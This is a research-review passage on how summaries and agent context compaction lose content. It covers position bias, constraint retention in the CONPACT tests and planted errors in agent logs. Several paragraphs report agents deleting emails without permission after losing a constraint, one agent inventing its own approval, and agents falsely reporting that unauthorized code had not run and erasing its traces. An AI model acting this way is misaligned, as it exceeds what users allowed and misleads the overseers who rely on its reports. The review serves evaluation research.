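Model graders that read the whole source can have a position effect of their own. Wan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge summaries that people had already marked as faithful or not. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, averaged 64.1 across eight datasets, compared with 50 for guessing.

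The researchers then reordered the documents for the grader and left the summaries unchanged. On MultiNews, the grader's balanced accuracy rose from 52.2 to 60.0 when the documents most similar to the summary came first. On a set of chemistry papers, it fell from 63.4 to 57.4 when those documents were in the middle. No order was best on every dataset, and each of these two datasets had only 90 summaries, so a few changed verdicts could account for much of the difference. Still, if a grader's accuracy varies with position, a U-shaped curve may come partly from the grader rather than the summaries.

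Wan and colleagues recommend judging the summary against one document at a time and taking the highest score. This was almost as accurate (63.3), and the order of the documents can't affect it. SummHay's grader avoids the problem by never reading the documents.

### Attempts to even out the summaries

Wan and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o's summaries more evenly faithful to different parts of the input. Telling the model to focus on the middle documents improved faithfulness to the middle document in two of five datasets. On PubMed, however, faithfulness to the middle improved most when the model was told to focus on the top.

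More elaborate methods did worse than the plain prompt on every dataset. These included summarizing each document separately and merging the results, combining summaries of every possible document order, and incremental updating, which revises a running summary after each new document. Incremental updating tended either to keep the first document's content or to replace it with the last document's, so some middle documents had no sentences in the summary. An agent that repeatedly compacts its context works in much the same way.

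*On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* reports that merging and incremental updating both reduced Llama 2's reliance on the beginning of the source, while an instruction to focus elsewhere did not. This can be consistent with Wan and colleagues' results, because the first paper counted where the summary's words came from, while Wan and colleagues measured whether summaries' statements were true. A method can spread a summary more evenly over the source and also introduce more mistakes.

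### The same articles in every order

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, varied the order of real news articles. Ma collected 120 articles about abortion and arranged them in 40 groups of three articles of similar length, with one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words for each of the six possible orders of each group, so every article appeared twice in each position.

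Three automatic measures compared the overview with each article. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, was 0.021 to 0.038 higher for the article placed first, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Scores for the second and third articles did not differ. ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, and SummaC, which estimates whether the article supports the overview, showed no significant effect of position.

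Ma suggests that the model adopted the vocabulary and framing of whichever article came first. That would affect a reader's impression, but it is weak evidence about omissions, since a summary can share the first article's tone and still report the main facts of all three. The experiment also covered only one model and one subject.

### What summaries of court cases leave out

Elaraby and Litman (2026), in *ARC*, measured omissions directly in texts where people had marked the important arguments. They used 1,049 Canadian court cases, averaging about 4,400 words, and 40 papers on computer graphics. One model split each argument into single facts, and another marked each fact as reported, missing or wrong in the summary. In one case about a search warrant, a summary left out that the police were looking for weapons and that the case involved an attempted robbery. The summary reported one in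 three facts from each of two arguments and every fact from the third argument, for an average of 0.56.

Eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters wrote the summaries. They were given the length of the human-written summary but not told what to look for. On the court cases, the best model scored 0.73 and the human summaries scored 0.98. On the papers, the best model scored about 0.80, close to the human summaries' 0.81 to 0.84. The models' summaries omitted far more facts than they got wrong. On the court cases, they omitted 28% to 47% of the facts and got 3% to 6% wrong, depending on the model.

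Court cases resemble agent logs in that their important content is sparse. Only 7.7% of the court case text was marked as arguments, but those arguments made up two thirds of the human summaries. In the papers, 74% of the text contained arguments.

Elaraby and Litman also traced where the summaries' content came from. The models drew mostly on the beginning and end of both the papers and the court cases. Human summaries of the papers showed a similar pattern, but those of the court cases showed no fixed pattern. Drawing mostly on the beginning and end therefore suited the papers but made the models' summaries of court cases worse.

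For the court cases, all eight models covered arguments slightly less well when the arguments' average position was later, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.21. This measure can miss a dip in the middle, because arguments split between the two ends can have the same average position as arguments in the middle. The type of content also mattered, as models reported conclusions better than the legal questions behind them, even in cases where at least 80% of the arguments were near the beginning or the end.

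### When uneven use is good judgment

The central weakness of tracing is that importance varies with position in real documents, so a summary that uses the source unevenly may still have the right content. Journalists, for example, put the most important facts first. When people marked the most important sentences in 100 news articles for *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), nearly 60% of their choices were in the first third, about 25% in the second and 15% in the last. *Earlier Isn't Always Better* (2019) notes that other kinds of text, such as meeting minutes, do not share this pattern.

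Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024), in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, define position bias as how far model summaries differ from human summaries in where they draw their content. They divide each article into ten segments, find which segments the human and model summaries draw on, and calculate the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is the average distance that content would have to move to turn one into the other.

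Under this definition, a model that draws equally on all parts of an article can count as more biased than one that draws mostly on the beginning. Suppose, in a simplified example with three segments, people draw 60%, 25% and 15% of their summaries from the first, middle and last thirds of an article, and a model draws 80%, 15% and 5%. The model's distance from the human distribution is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 segments. A second model that draws equally on all three thirds has a distance of 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.45.

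By this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo showed little bias on three of four datasets. The fourth required summaries of one or two sentences, sometimes for articles of more than 200 sentences. Human summaries drew evenly on these articles, but the models favored the beginning. A very tight length limit may therefore bring out a position effect that is not visible in longer summaries.

Human judgments of which sentences matter are not a neutral standard either. Readers may mark early sentences because those sentences matter most, or because the readers stop before the end. But *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024) found no noticeable position preference in human summaries of collections of tweets, which have no natural order.

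Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, measured how much position alone can mislead, using 120 web pages on which at least 12 readers had highlighted passages. Keeping only the first 20% of the sentences appeared to favor the highlighted ones by 9.7 percentage points. That advantage fell to 0.3 points when the researchers compared each highlighted sentence only with others of similar length and position on the same page.

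When asked to rank sentences by importance, GPT-5.4 kept highlighted sentences 19.6 points more often than their matched neighbors, and Claude Opus 5 kept them 21.3 points more often. On the pages where a comparison was possible, GPT-5.4 predicted the other readers' highlights about as well as a single reader did. These models can therefore use more than position to identify what readers value, at least when they rank sentences instead of writing a summary.

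Correcting for position alone was not enough, because highlighted sentences also tend to be longer. In simulated data with no real preference, this correction still found a preference in 20% to 36% of cases, when the expected rate was 2.5%. Matching on both position and length kept false alarms to between 4.5% and 7%, but 38% of the highlighted sentences had no suitable match and were dropped. Matching also can't show whether the middle of a document is neglected, because it compares sentences only with others at the same position.

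### What reordering repairs and what it breaks

Moving the same content to different places separates the effect of position from that of importance. This works well for separate items such as Ma's articles, but random shuffling is not always enough. *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* found no notable position preference in model summaries of shuffled tweets. According to Ma, however, the same study found that summaries could favor whichever group came first when the tweets were sorted by dialect, so that position lined up with a difference in content.

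Reordering the parts of a single document also changes the text. A scientific paper whose results come before its methods is harder to follow, and a model that has learned to take the main findings from the two ends will draw on the wrong sections. A worse summary may therefore reflect a habit that works well on ordinary papers. When Wan and colleagues rearranged sections, faithfulness scores on the two sets of papers rose by at most 2.1 points, but they did not measure whether the summaries left out more.

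Sorting documents by importance relies on software to decide which ones are important. Wan and colleagues judged importance by similarity to a reference summary, so an important document that the reference barely mentions would end up in the wrong place. Sorting also puts the important documents next to each other, as it did in SummHay's position experiment.

The steps of an agent's log have to stay in order, but testers could give a model the complete logs of five unrelated runs and rotate their order. That would show whether summaries neglect whichever run comes third, but not whether they neglect step 52 of a single run.

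## Planting instructions and errors in agent trajectories

A user can give an instruction at almost any point in an agent's run, so testers can move a planted instruction around a log and keep the log coherent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost in Context Compaction* to find out which instructions survive compaction.

They planted side constraints, instructions about how the agent should carry out a task, such as "don't act until I tell you to." A side constraint stays in force until the user changes or withdraws it, or until its scope ends. Removing it doesn't change the task itself, so a summarizer that focuses on the task can drop the constraint and still write a summary the agent can work from. Nobody notices the loss until the agent does something the user had ruled out.

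### How CONPACT works

Wang and colleagues' test suite, CONPACT, has 15 handwritten constraints, three in each of five categories: what the agent may do, what information it may reveal, how it reaches an answer, which of several equally good options it picks, and the form of its replies. One constraint forbids the agent to send emails for the user, and another requires it to use metric units.

The filler comes from existing logs, which the researchers cropped and joined to make inputs of about 100,000 tokens. That is roughly 80% of a 128,000-token window, about where compaction would start. To keep a joined log on related subjects, software starts with one log and keeps adding the unused log closest in meaning to those already chosen. The three sources have very different structures:

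| Source | Type of log | Turns per input | User messages per input | Logs joined per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | People's conversations with ChatGPT | 519 | 257 | 128 |
| Hermes Agent | Runs of an agent that uses tools | 120 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenResearcher | Long research runs with web search | 311 | 1 | 1 |

Combining each source's 50 inputs with the 15 constraints gives 750 cases per source. The researchers add the constraint to the first user message (top), the middle one or the last one (bottom), or repeat it in several messages chosen at random. In the main experiment, the constraint is in the first message and starts with "For the rest of this session."

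The researchers then compact each input in several ways. Recent-5 keeps the last five turns, and LLMLingua-2 deletes words until about 500 tokens remain. The other methods have a language model write a summary using one of two prompts. Anthropic's prompt instructs the model to include anything that would help to continue the task, such as its state and the next steps. The Pi prompt, which the agent software OpenClaw uses, specifies fixed sections for the summary, including one for the user's constraints and preferences.

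### Retention and compliance

Retention is the share of planted constraints still present in the compacted text. GPT-5.4 reads each constraint and the compacted text and answers yes or no to whether the constraint is still there. It agreed with a person on all 50 cases that the person marked without seeing its answers, and with Gemini 3.5 Flash on 98.5% of 1,985 cases.

Compliance is how often a model then obeys the constraint. The researchers add a new request, such as an email to Sarah saying that the user will be late, and offer two responses. If the user has forbidden the agent to send emails, the right response is to write a draft and stop. The model, gpt-oss-120b, would choose the right response about half the time without knowing the constraint, so Wang and colleagues subtract this baseline:

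Effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the constraint) ÷ (compliance with the constraint restated − compliance without the constraint)

When gpt-oss-120b compacted the Hermes Agent logs with Anthropic's prompt, compliance was 58.5%. It was 46.1% without the constraint and 98.3% when the constraint was restated after the summary, directly before the new request. Effective retention was therefore (58.5 − 46.1) ÷ (98.3 − 46.1) = 23.8%. From the 58.5% alone, the model would seem to have kept most of the constraints.

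Effective retention can be above zero even when no constraints survive compaction. LLMLingua-2 scored 7.5% on the Hermes Agent logs, although it kept none of the constraints. The baseline is measured on the full log, but the model answers from a much shorter text after compaction, and that difference alone may change its answers. Measuring the baseline on a compacted log that never contained the constraint would remove this problem.

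The two fixed responses may also make compliance look easier than it is. For six of the constraints, the researchers let the model write its own reply or call a tool. It complied 31.8% of the time after compaction and 27.8% of the time without the constraint, so effective retention was only 5.5%. When they restated the constraint, it complied 99.7% of the time.

### How many constraints survived

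The table shows retention, in percent, for constraints in the first user message:

| Compaction method | Hermes Agent | OpenResearcher | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent-5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
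| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

Wang and colleagues report that the methods retained 17% of the constraints on average, the mean of these 24 figures. This average depends heavily on which methods are included. The open models that write summaries average 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%, although its inputs were more than twice as long, at 220,000 tokens. The researchers did not test larger commercial models because of the cost, so the 17% is not an estimate for the best models of late 2026.

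The prompt can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.4-mini kept 26% of the constraints in the OpenResearcher logs with Anthropic's prompt and 98% with the Pi prompt, which has a place to put them. On WildChat, however, the Pi prompt did worse. Adding a sentence to Anthropic's prompt that told the model to preserve every lasting constraint raised retention on WildChat from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3. Telling a summarizer what to look for helps, but both models still lost most of the constraints.

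Wording and repetition had smaller effects. With gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's prompt, retention on the Hermes Agent logs was 9.1% for a plain constraint, 18.5% when it began "For the rest of this session", 22.0% when it began "This is an important constraint", and 24.1% with both phrases. On WildChat, repeating a constraint up to ten times raised retention, but the gains had leveled off by about 30 repetitions.

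Models also broke constraints without compaction. With the full Hermes Agent log, gpt-oss-120b complied in 65.1% of cases, compared with 98.3% when the constraint came right before the request. Qwen3 complied in 45.7% of cases with the full log and 44.5% without the constraint, so a constraint 100,000 tokens back hardly affected it. After compaction by gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3's compliance rose to 59.8%, which suggests that a summary can help a model that ignores distant instructions even if it keeps only some of them.

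### Length and position

Retention was about 90% on Hermes Agent logs of 10,000 tokens and fell substantially as the logs got longer. The summaries stayed almost the same length. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b's summaries averaged 533 tokens for 10,000-token logs and 631 for 100,000-token logs. A summary of a longer log therefore has to fit the constraints and about ten times as much other material into nearly the same space.

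Most methods also kept a constraint more often when it came later. This is similar to what Veseli and colleagues found in nearly full context windows, where performance was worst for facts at the beginning. It is not the U shape of the lost-in-the-middle effect, because constraints in the middle survived more often than those at the top.

Wang and colleagues think the reason is distance. The request to summarize comes after the log, so a constraint near the end is closer to it. To test this, they repeated the experiment with inputs of 50,000 tokens. Halving the log brings a constraint at the top about 50,000 tokens closer to the request and one in the middle about 25,000 tokens closer, but hardly moves one at the bottom. Retention on the Hermes Agent logs, with gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, changed accordingly:

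| Position of the constraint | 100,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user message | 36% | 59% | +23 |
| Middle user message | 57% | 70% | +13 |
| Last user message | 80% | 81% | +1 |

The result fits both their explanation and another one. A Hermes Agent input joins about seven separate runs, so a constraint in the first message belongs to a task that ended long ago. A summarizer may reasonably treat the constraint as out of date, even if it includes the words "For the rest of this session." Shorter inputs contain fewer later tasks, which would also improve coverage of the earliest constraints most. Testers could distinguish the two explanations by using single runs with many user messages.

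The paper describes the tool-heavy Hermes Agent logs as an exception to the trend, although the figures above show a steep rise on those logs. The exception probably concerns Recent-5. In a chat, the last five turns include the user's last message, but an agent may add dozens of turns of tool use after that message, so the last five turns no longer include it.

Counting position in user messages causes further problems. The middle message of nine may not be halfway through the log, because one request can lead to far more tool use than another. OpenResearcher logs have only one user message, at the start, so the top, middle and bottom positions are all the same place. Wang and colleagues allow a repeated constraint at most once per user message, but they don't discuss the overlap of the other positions. Only the joined logs can therefore provide evidence about position.

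### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues also tested what an agent does after it loses a constraint. They modeled the experiment on an incident reported in February 2026, in which an OpenClaw agent began deleting the emails of a Meta AI alignment director after compaction. Their agent, running on gpt-oss-120b, had to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, and was told "don't act until I tell you to." It had a tool for deleting emails, and the software didn't ask for approval before a deletion.

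The software compacted the context once, when it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then sent one of five messages, such as "Keep going," none of which gave permission to delete anything. The researchers took 20 runs to the point of compaction and continued each run five times, once with each message, for a total of 100 sessions.

The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the constraint (37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). In one session, the summary also changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails.

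The 100 sessions contain only 20 different summaries, so they are less informative than 100 independent runs. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but this also rests on only 20 runs. If the true deletion rate were 10%, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing no deletions. Stronger evidence comes from repeating the sessions from the same summaries and mailbox state, with the constraint restated in the first message after compaction. This cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

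The 13 remaining cases show that an agent can break a constraint it has just read. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### A separate list of constraints

To prevent the losses, Wang and colleagues store the constraints in a separate list instead of relying on the summarizer to preserve them. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives for instructions meant to last. It also receives the agent's previous message, so it can interpret phrases such as "do that from now on," and the existing list, so it doesn't add duplicates. After compaction, the software attaches the list to the end of the summary.

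The list contained 93.7% of the planted constraints for Hermes Agent, 95.1% for OpenResearcher and 90.3% for WildChat. Compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%, close to the level reached when the researchers restated the constraint themselves. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) similarly found that compaction dropped standing rules that agents had obeyed while they could see them, and that pinning the rules outside the summary restored compliance.

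The extractor has an easier task than the summarizer, because it reads one message at a time and looks for lasting instructions. Its retention score also doesn't fall if it lists instructions that the user never meant to last. The procedure only adds entries to the list, so if the user later tells the agent to go ahead and delete the emails, "don't act until I tell you to" stays on the list and the model has to infer that it no longer applies.

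A summary can also contain invented rules. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) compared the summaries that agents write for themselves with a record of what each agent was permitted to do. Two AI readers confirmed an unsupported restriction in 1.2% to 2.4% of the readable summaries and an unsupported permission in 0.1% to 1.3%. The readers saw only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged, so they may have missed some cases. Invented permissions appear to be much rarer than lost constraints, but a test that measures only retention can't detect them.

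CONPACT tests something narrower than what the manager wants to know. It plants instructions in user messages, but the disabled check at step 52 is an agent action, so an extractor that reads only user messages would miss it. The summaries are also written for an agent that has to continue the task, which is why studies such as *CompAct-Bench* (2026) score compaction by how well the agent performs afterwards. An agent may need to know that the user wants metric units but not that a backup failed if somebody has since repaired it, while the manager would probably want to read about the backup.

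### Facts in tool output

Testers who plant facts in tool output have to keep the rest of the log consistent with them. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *AgentLongBench* by using software to generate the whole log from the rules of a puzzle. The player must identify a hidden item, such as a Pokémon character, from its attributes. Each round contains a tool call, the tool's response, a guess and the puzzle's feedback. After a wrong guess, the feedback lists the guessed item's attributes and shows which ones match and whether each number is too high or too low.

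Software writes every round of the game without using a language model, so the testers know all the facts in the log, and each round follows from the one before. The logs range from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. In one version, codes replace all names and attributes so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about Pokémon. On shorter logs, GPT-4.1 correctly worked out which items were still possible about 30% to 40% of the time with real names, but nearly all models scored close to zero with codes.

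The researchers also vary the form of the tool's responses. A concise response gives only the items that match all the requested attributes, and a log needs hundreds of rounds to reach its full length. A verbose response gives a complete list for each attribute, so the log has fewer rounds but much denser ones. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy on logs of 128,000 tokens, along with the average number of tokens that a model has to go through to collect the evidence for one answer:

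| Tool responses | Location of the answer | Tokens to go through | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Puzzle feedback | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | Puzzle feedback | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Tool output | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Tool output | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy falls as the amount of text the model must go through rises, even though all the logs have the same length. Fang and colleagues conclude that this amount explains the difficulty better than total length does. But the comparison has only four points, and the questions about tool output ask for different things than the questions about the feedback. If the finding holds, an event in a long tool response would be harder to summarize than the same event in a short one, so testers should record the size of the surrounding output along with the step number.

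They also gave Qwen3-30B-A3B four memory systems, which store or condense the history so that the model doesn't have to read all of it. The model did better at most lengths when it read the log itself. Fang and colleagues attribute this partly to the puzzle, in which every piece of feedback can be necessary, so losing any of it breaks the chain of reasoning. Most real logs contain much more that a summary can safely leave out.

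AgentLongBench tests models with specific questions and doesn't compare results by position in the input. Testers could adapt it to summaries by asking a model to write up what it had learned about the hidden item, then checking the text against the puzzle's record.

### Errors planted in runs

Several research groups have planted errors in agent runs to train or test models that find them. *AgenTracer* (2025) collected more than 2,000 runs with a known decisive error, partly by adding faults to successful runs and partly by correcting failed runs to see which change made them succeed. *Aegis* (2025) took successful runs by groups of agents and corrupted what an agent received or produced, so the researchers knew which agent was at fault and what kind of error it had made. Both score whether a model can identify the source of the failure. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories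 for Medical Agent* (2026) varies the position of errors, putting them before or after correct reasoning, and measures how much trajectory quality falls.

These studies tell the model to look for a fault. No published study appears to plant errors at chosen steps of an agent's run, ask for an ordinary written report, and measure how an error's position affects whether the report mentions it, though a few come close.

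Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, placed a file in an agent's workspace that could run unauthorized code during routine work. They gave 15 models a simple data-processing task and recorded changes to the files from outside the agent's environment. The code ran in 62 of 90 trials, and in 49 of those the agent never mentioned the security issue. In three trials, the agent said in its final report that the code had not run, including one trial in which it had run 19 times.

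Some agents also deleted or overwrote the file that the code had left behind. Graders needed the outside record to catch these cases, because they would have missed them by comparing the report only with the final state of the workspace. The omissions don't all have the same cause. In 52 of the 62 trials, the agent had not identified the mechanism by the time the code first ran. Its report may have left out the problem because the agent never understood it, whereas a separate summarizer with the full log might have recognized it. The runs were also short, with a median of 11 steps, and the researchers did not choose when the code would run.

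*LEGION* (2026) can help distinguish these causes. Agents investigate records in which known attack events are hidden among irrelevant ones. One score measures the share of attack events that came up during the investigation, and another measures the share of expected findings in the written report. An agent that scores high on the first and low on the second saw the evidence but failed to report what it meant.

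In *SLS-Bench*, Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl (2026) test summaries of logs directly, though the logs come from computer systems instead of agents. They turned 90 real incident reports into synthetic logs, averaging 56,000 entries each, and had 14 models summarize them. Another model graded each summary against a reference. The best models reconstructed the overall incident well but were weaker at describing how it unfolded and supporting their statements with evidence. Every log moves from normal operation to the triggering event and then to its consequences, so the results can't separate the effect of an event's importance from the effect of its position.

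Without planted events, testers have to rely on general judgments of quality. In *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote reports about 150 failed agent runs, and six experts and a model rated the reports. The experts gave one set of reports 40 out of 100, while the model rater gave it 80.7. Neither rating shows which failures the reports left out.

### Clean copies and consistent logs

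Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows why each faulty log needs a clean copy. He built a simulated customer-support desk in which a script handles each request correctly in six steps. Software then introduces an error into one step, such as issuing a refund without checking the customer's eligibility, and replays the run so that the tools' responses stay consistent with the error. This produced 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones.

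A model given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones. Four of the six types of error did not change the reply, so for these the model received the same text for the faulty run and its clean original. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these errors, depending on the type, and flagged the matching clean runs at the same rates. When the same model was given all the steps and instructions to check each one, it flagged every one of these errors and no clean runs.

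Testers can do the same subtraction in a coverage test by using copies of the migration log without the planted events. Matching each faulty log with its own clean copy also removes the effect of differences between logs, since some may prompt more warnings than others.

Replaying works in Mohammadi's simulation because a fixed script decides every step. A real agent would react to an error, which could change its later steps. Testers who plant the disabled check at step 8 in one run and step 52 in another would get logs that differ in more than the check's position, so they could not attribute a difference in coverage to position alone. Editing a finished log lets them control the position, but later steps may contradict the error. They can reduce the problem by planting events with few consequences, such as a warning that the agent ignores, or by running the agent many times for each position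 and comparing averages.

### Citing steps

SummHay's scoring would work for agent trajectories with few changes. Testers would list the steps that contain each planted event, as SummHay's table does for documents, and the summary would cite step numbers. *CodeTracer* (2026) already calculates precision, recall and F1 this way for the steps that contributed to a coding agent's failure.

Suppose that testers plant the billing instruction, three server timeouts and the disabled check in the migration log, and a summary reports only some of them:

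| Planted event | Steps | What the summary reports | Steps it cites | Coverage | F1 | Coverage × F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing instruction | 8 | The full instruction | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Repeated timeouts | 20, 48, 77 | A single timeout | 20, 21 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Disabled check | 52 | Nothing | – | 0 | – | 0 |

The coverage score is 50, the citation score is 70 and the joint score is 40.

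The citation score is much harsher for an event that occurs at a single step than it is in SummHay, where each insight has at least five sources. A summary that cites step 53 for the disabled check scores zero, although a manager who opened the log there would see the event just above. A summary that cites steps 50 to 55 has a precision of one in six and an F1 of 29. Testers could instead have summaries cite longer units. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) divides trajectories into spans, each covering steps with one local aim, such as searching or checking a result. Citing spans would give credit for near misses, but the reader would have more text to check.

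Testers also have to decide which steps count as sources. For the disabled check, a good summary might cite both step 52 and the misleading message at step 100 that all checks have passed. *HANSEL* (2026), which describes a tool for checking web agents' answers, labeled a step as evidence if a person would need it to trace or verify the answer. Testers could apply that rule and treat steps that merely repeat the event as optional, so that citing them doesn't affect the score. They also need a rule for events that consist of something missing. When a run in Mohammadi's test stopped too early, he labeled the last completed step as the error, and a model that named the missing next step got no credit.

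Half credit may be too generous for trajectories. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a model questions about coding runs and compared its answers from the agent's reports with its answers from the full record. Two people then examined 195 of the facts that the reports had failed to convey. They estimated that 55% to 59% of the shortfall came from facts mentioned without enough detail, and 34% to 42% from facts not mentioned at all. Adding a bare mention of a fact to a report did not improve the answers, but adding supporting evidence did.

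A summary of the migration that says "some validation issues occurred" would probably earn half credit for the disabled check, though the manager could not tell from it that the agent had switched the check off or that 300 records were still wrong. Testers can score these details separately, or have a second model answer questions about them using only the summary.

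## Deciding which events a summary should contain

Testers who plant an event in a log also decide that a good summary should mention it. A one-page summary of a hundred steps has to omit most of them, so a model may leave the event out because it rated it as less important than the testers did.

Models are fairly consistent about what they keep when they shorten a text. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), 13 models from 2023 and 2024 summarized medical abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts in 10 to 200 words, and the researchers checked which questions about the text each summary contained the answers to. When a model repeated its summaries, it prioritized the questions almost identically (an average correlation of 0.98), but its priorities matched the ratings of 18 experts only weakly (0.24). All three physicians gave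 the top rating to a study's significant statistical results, which the models mostly left out of summaries under 100 words. The experts also disagreed with each other, especially about astrophysics papers, where their ratings had a correlation of only 0.16, compared with 0.60 for meetings.

Disagreement about an event's importance matters less when the test compares coverage of the same event at different positions. But if a model treats the event as too minor to include at any position, coverage is always zero and the test can't detect a position effect.

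### Four ways to choose the events

Testers can choose the expected events by counting how often each one occurs, as in SummHay. They can ask people to mark the important events. They can write questions someone may ask later and list the events needed to answer them. They can also remove an event from the agent's context and see whether the agent still finishes its task.

Suppose a model summarizes the migration log at step 80 of 100. The manager marks the events she wants to hear about, and a colleague will later ask how much time to set aside for the next migration:

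| Event | Steps | Recurs | Marked by the manager | Needed for the later question | Needed to finish the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server times out and a retry works | 20, 48, 77 | yes | – | – | – |
| The user gives the address of the new server | 35 | – | – | – | yes |
| The agent disables the check on 300 records | 52 | – | yes | – | – |
| Copying the orders table takes 41 minutes | 60 | – | – | yes | – |
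| The agent deletes an old export folder to free space | 66 | – | yes | – | – |

A summary that mentions only the disabled check and the deleted folder scores 100 for coverage against the manager's marks and 0 against each of the other three lists.

Counting events takes little effort, but it misses anything that happens once, and the most frequent events in an agent's log are usually routine, such as opening a file. People who mark events by hand normally have to read the whole log. Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026), in *BABA-Bench*, avoided this by setting the rules before the agents started. They used 47 real cases in which an advocate helped a patient get care. For each case, a model drafted a list of required outcomes and prohibited actions, and expert advocates corrected it. Software then checked every action in 1,974 agent runs, for example whether the agent had the patient's consent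 before it sent records to a clinic.

### Questions that come later

In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model could answer questions from a text it had shortened before seeing them. They used 300 paragraphs from a reading test, each with at least three questions. The model saw only the first question and kept the quarter of the sentences most likely to be needed to answer it. It then answered all the questions from those sentences.

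A seven-sentence paragraph was about the Russian writer Alexander Pushkin. The first question was whether he was a published and recognized author, so the model kept only the two sentences that answered it. A later question was what happened to him in 1820, when the government transferred him from the capital, and neither of those two sentences mentioned this.

For comparison, Yao and colleagues deleted sentences at random until the same number remained. On the first question, the model's accuracy was 77% with the sentences it had chosen and 67% with random ones. On the later questions, it was 67% with the chosen sentences and 68% with random ones, compared with 89% for the full text. Rejecting every proposed answer would have given an accuracy of 56%.

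Model-written summaries showed a similar pattern. When two models summarized the paragraphs without seeing any question, their summaries beat random deletion on the later questions by 7.6 and 10.9 points. When the models wrote summaries for the first question, one scored 2.9 points below random deletion on the later questions, and the other did not beat it by more than chance could explain.

The results were different for 390 customer-service logs, where the questions were about which order number or other identifier the agent would need for a tool call. Keeping the parts needed for the next call beat random deletion by 22.3 points on later calls, possibly because calls in the same run often concern the same order. LLMLingua-2, which deletes words and lost every constraint in the CONPACT tests, was among the best methods on the paragraphs but showed no clear gain on these logs.

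Random deletion is also a useful baseline for planted tests, because recurring events often remain after it. This happened when a program picked SummHay's documents at random. In the migration log, a random quarter of the steps has a 58% chance of containing at least one of the three timeouts.

### What the agent needs to carry on

In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that coverage scores are the wrong measure for compaction because they treat all the facts in the source as equally important. A fact matters only if the agent will need it later, and nobody knows which facts those will be during compaction. A summary that was sure to contain every necessary fact would have to be almost as long as the log.

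Their argument applies most directly to measures that count everything in the source. A planted test counts only the planted events, but it usually weights them equally, so an instruction to leave the billing table alone counts no more than a timeout that resolved itself. Testers could use different weights, but they would need a reason for each one.

Chen and colleagues use the agent's next steps to judge a summary. While one model writes the summary, the agent continues working with its full context. Another model then checks whether the summary supports the plan the agent is following and contains the facts the agent has just used. If either check fails, the software repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

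This check is meant to catch errors such as one that occurred in ordinary compaction. An agent searching the web had three candidate answers, Tom, Declan and Brian, and had partly verified Tom. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as still to be checked, and the agent never went back to Tom, the right answer. Omissions like this accounted for about 90% of the failures that the researchers traced to compaction.

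The method improved accuracy by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points in all 12 combinations of model, task type and compaction threshold. On programming tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-9B went from 22.0% to 30.8% at one threshold. Running the summarizer in parallel without the check saved time but barely changed accuracy.

However, the agent takes only two to four steps on average while the summarizer works. If it needs the new server's address at step 95 and the check covers steps 81 to 84, the check won't catch the missing address. Chen and colleagues found that most errors show up sooner. On programming tasks, 88% affected the agent's behavior within three steps.

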